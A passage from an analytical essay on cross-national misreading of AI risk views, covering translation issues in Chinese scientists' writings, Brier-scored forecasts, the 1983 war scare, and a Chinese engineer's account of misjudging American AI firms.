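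A reader of Chinese should check the key passages before anyone relies on the ratings. Huang's 2021 paper lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of danger, and Zhang has warned of machines with "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). An American might dismiss both as science fiction about machines with feelings. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang probably means a system with lasting goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan, which is close to what Western researchers worry about. Huang's paper is harder to defend, because it uses "consciousness" both for a dangerous quality and for the humanlike learning it recommends. A reader of Chinese can help identify that inconsistency but can't resolve it.

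New evidence would separate the explanations better than more argument about old speeches. Safety research costs money and staff, so it would be informative if Huang's institute published its own tests for loss of control by the end of 2027. An assessor who doubts that Huang's concern will lead to action might give this a 30% chance. A common way to score such a forecast is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The assessor would score 0.49 if the tests appeared and 0.09 if they didn't, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. One result says little about the assessor's judgement, but a few dozen would show whether it beats guessing. They might also reveal too much caution. Mandel and his colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and making the probabilities more extreme corrected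 much of the error.

Wrongly dismissing a rival's fears can be dangerous. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* describes a later official review which concluded that Soviet leaders had really feared war with the United States in 1983, that American intelligence had not taken this fear seriously enough, and that the assessments given to the president had therefore understated the risk.

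### Chinese misreadings of the United States

Chinese observers make similar mistakes about America. In *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), an engineer who leads an open-source AI project at a large Chinese technology company describes how people in China's AI community misread bad news from Silicon Valley. When Meta's effort to build superintelligence ran into trouble, many concluded that Meta's AI was finished. Chinese media also gloated too early over setbacks at OpenAI, although the engineer thinks its staff are sometimes better than anyone in China.

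The engineer blames this partly on planning instincts that have survived decades of economic reform. People used to systematic campaigns expect to win by targeting the industry's leaders. But when one American company struggles, others soon take its place, so its troubles are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. If this is right, these observers are projecting a Chinese idea of how industries compete onto the United States.

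This account comes from one anonymous engineer who studied in California and reads American AI forums, and the interviewer heavily edited and restructured the conversation. It can't show how common the mistake is or whether Chinese officials make it. A Chinese analyst could test for the mistake with the same checks, by writing down which American companies they expect to have the strongest models in a year and later comparing the list with what happened.
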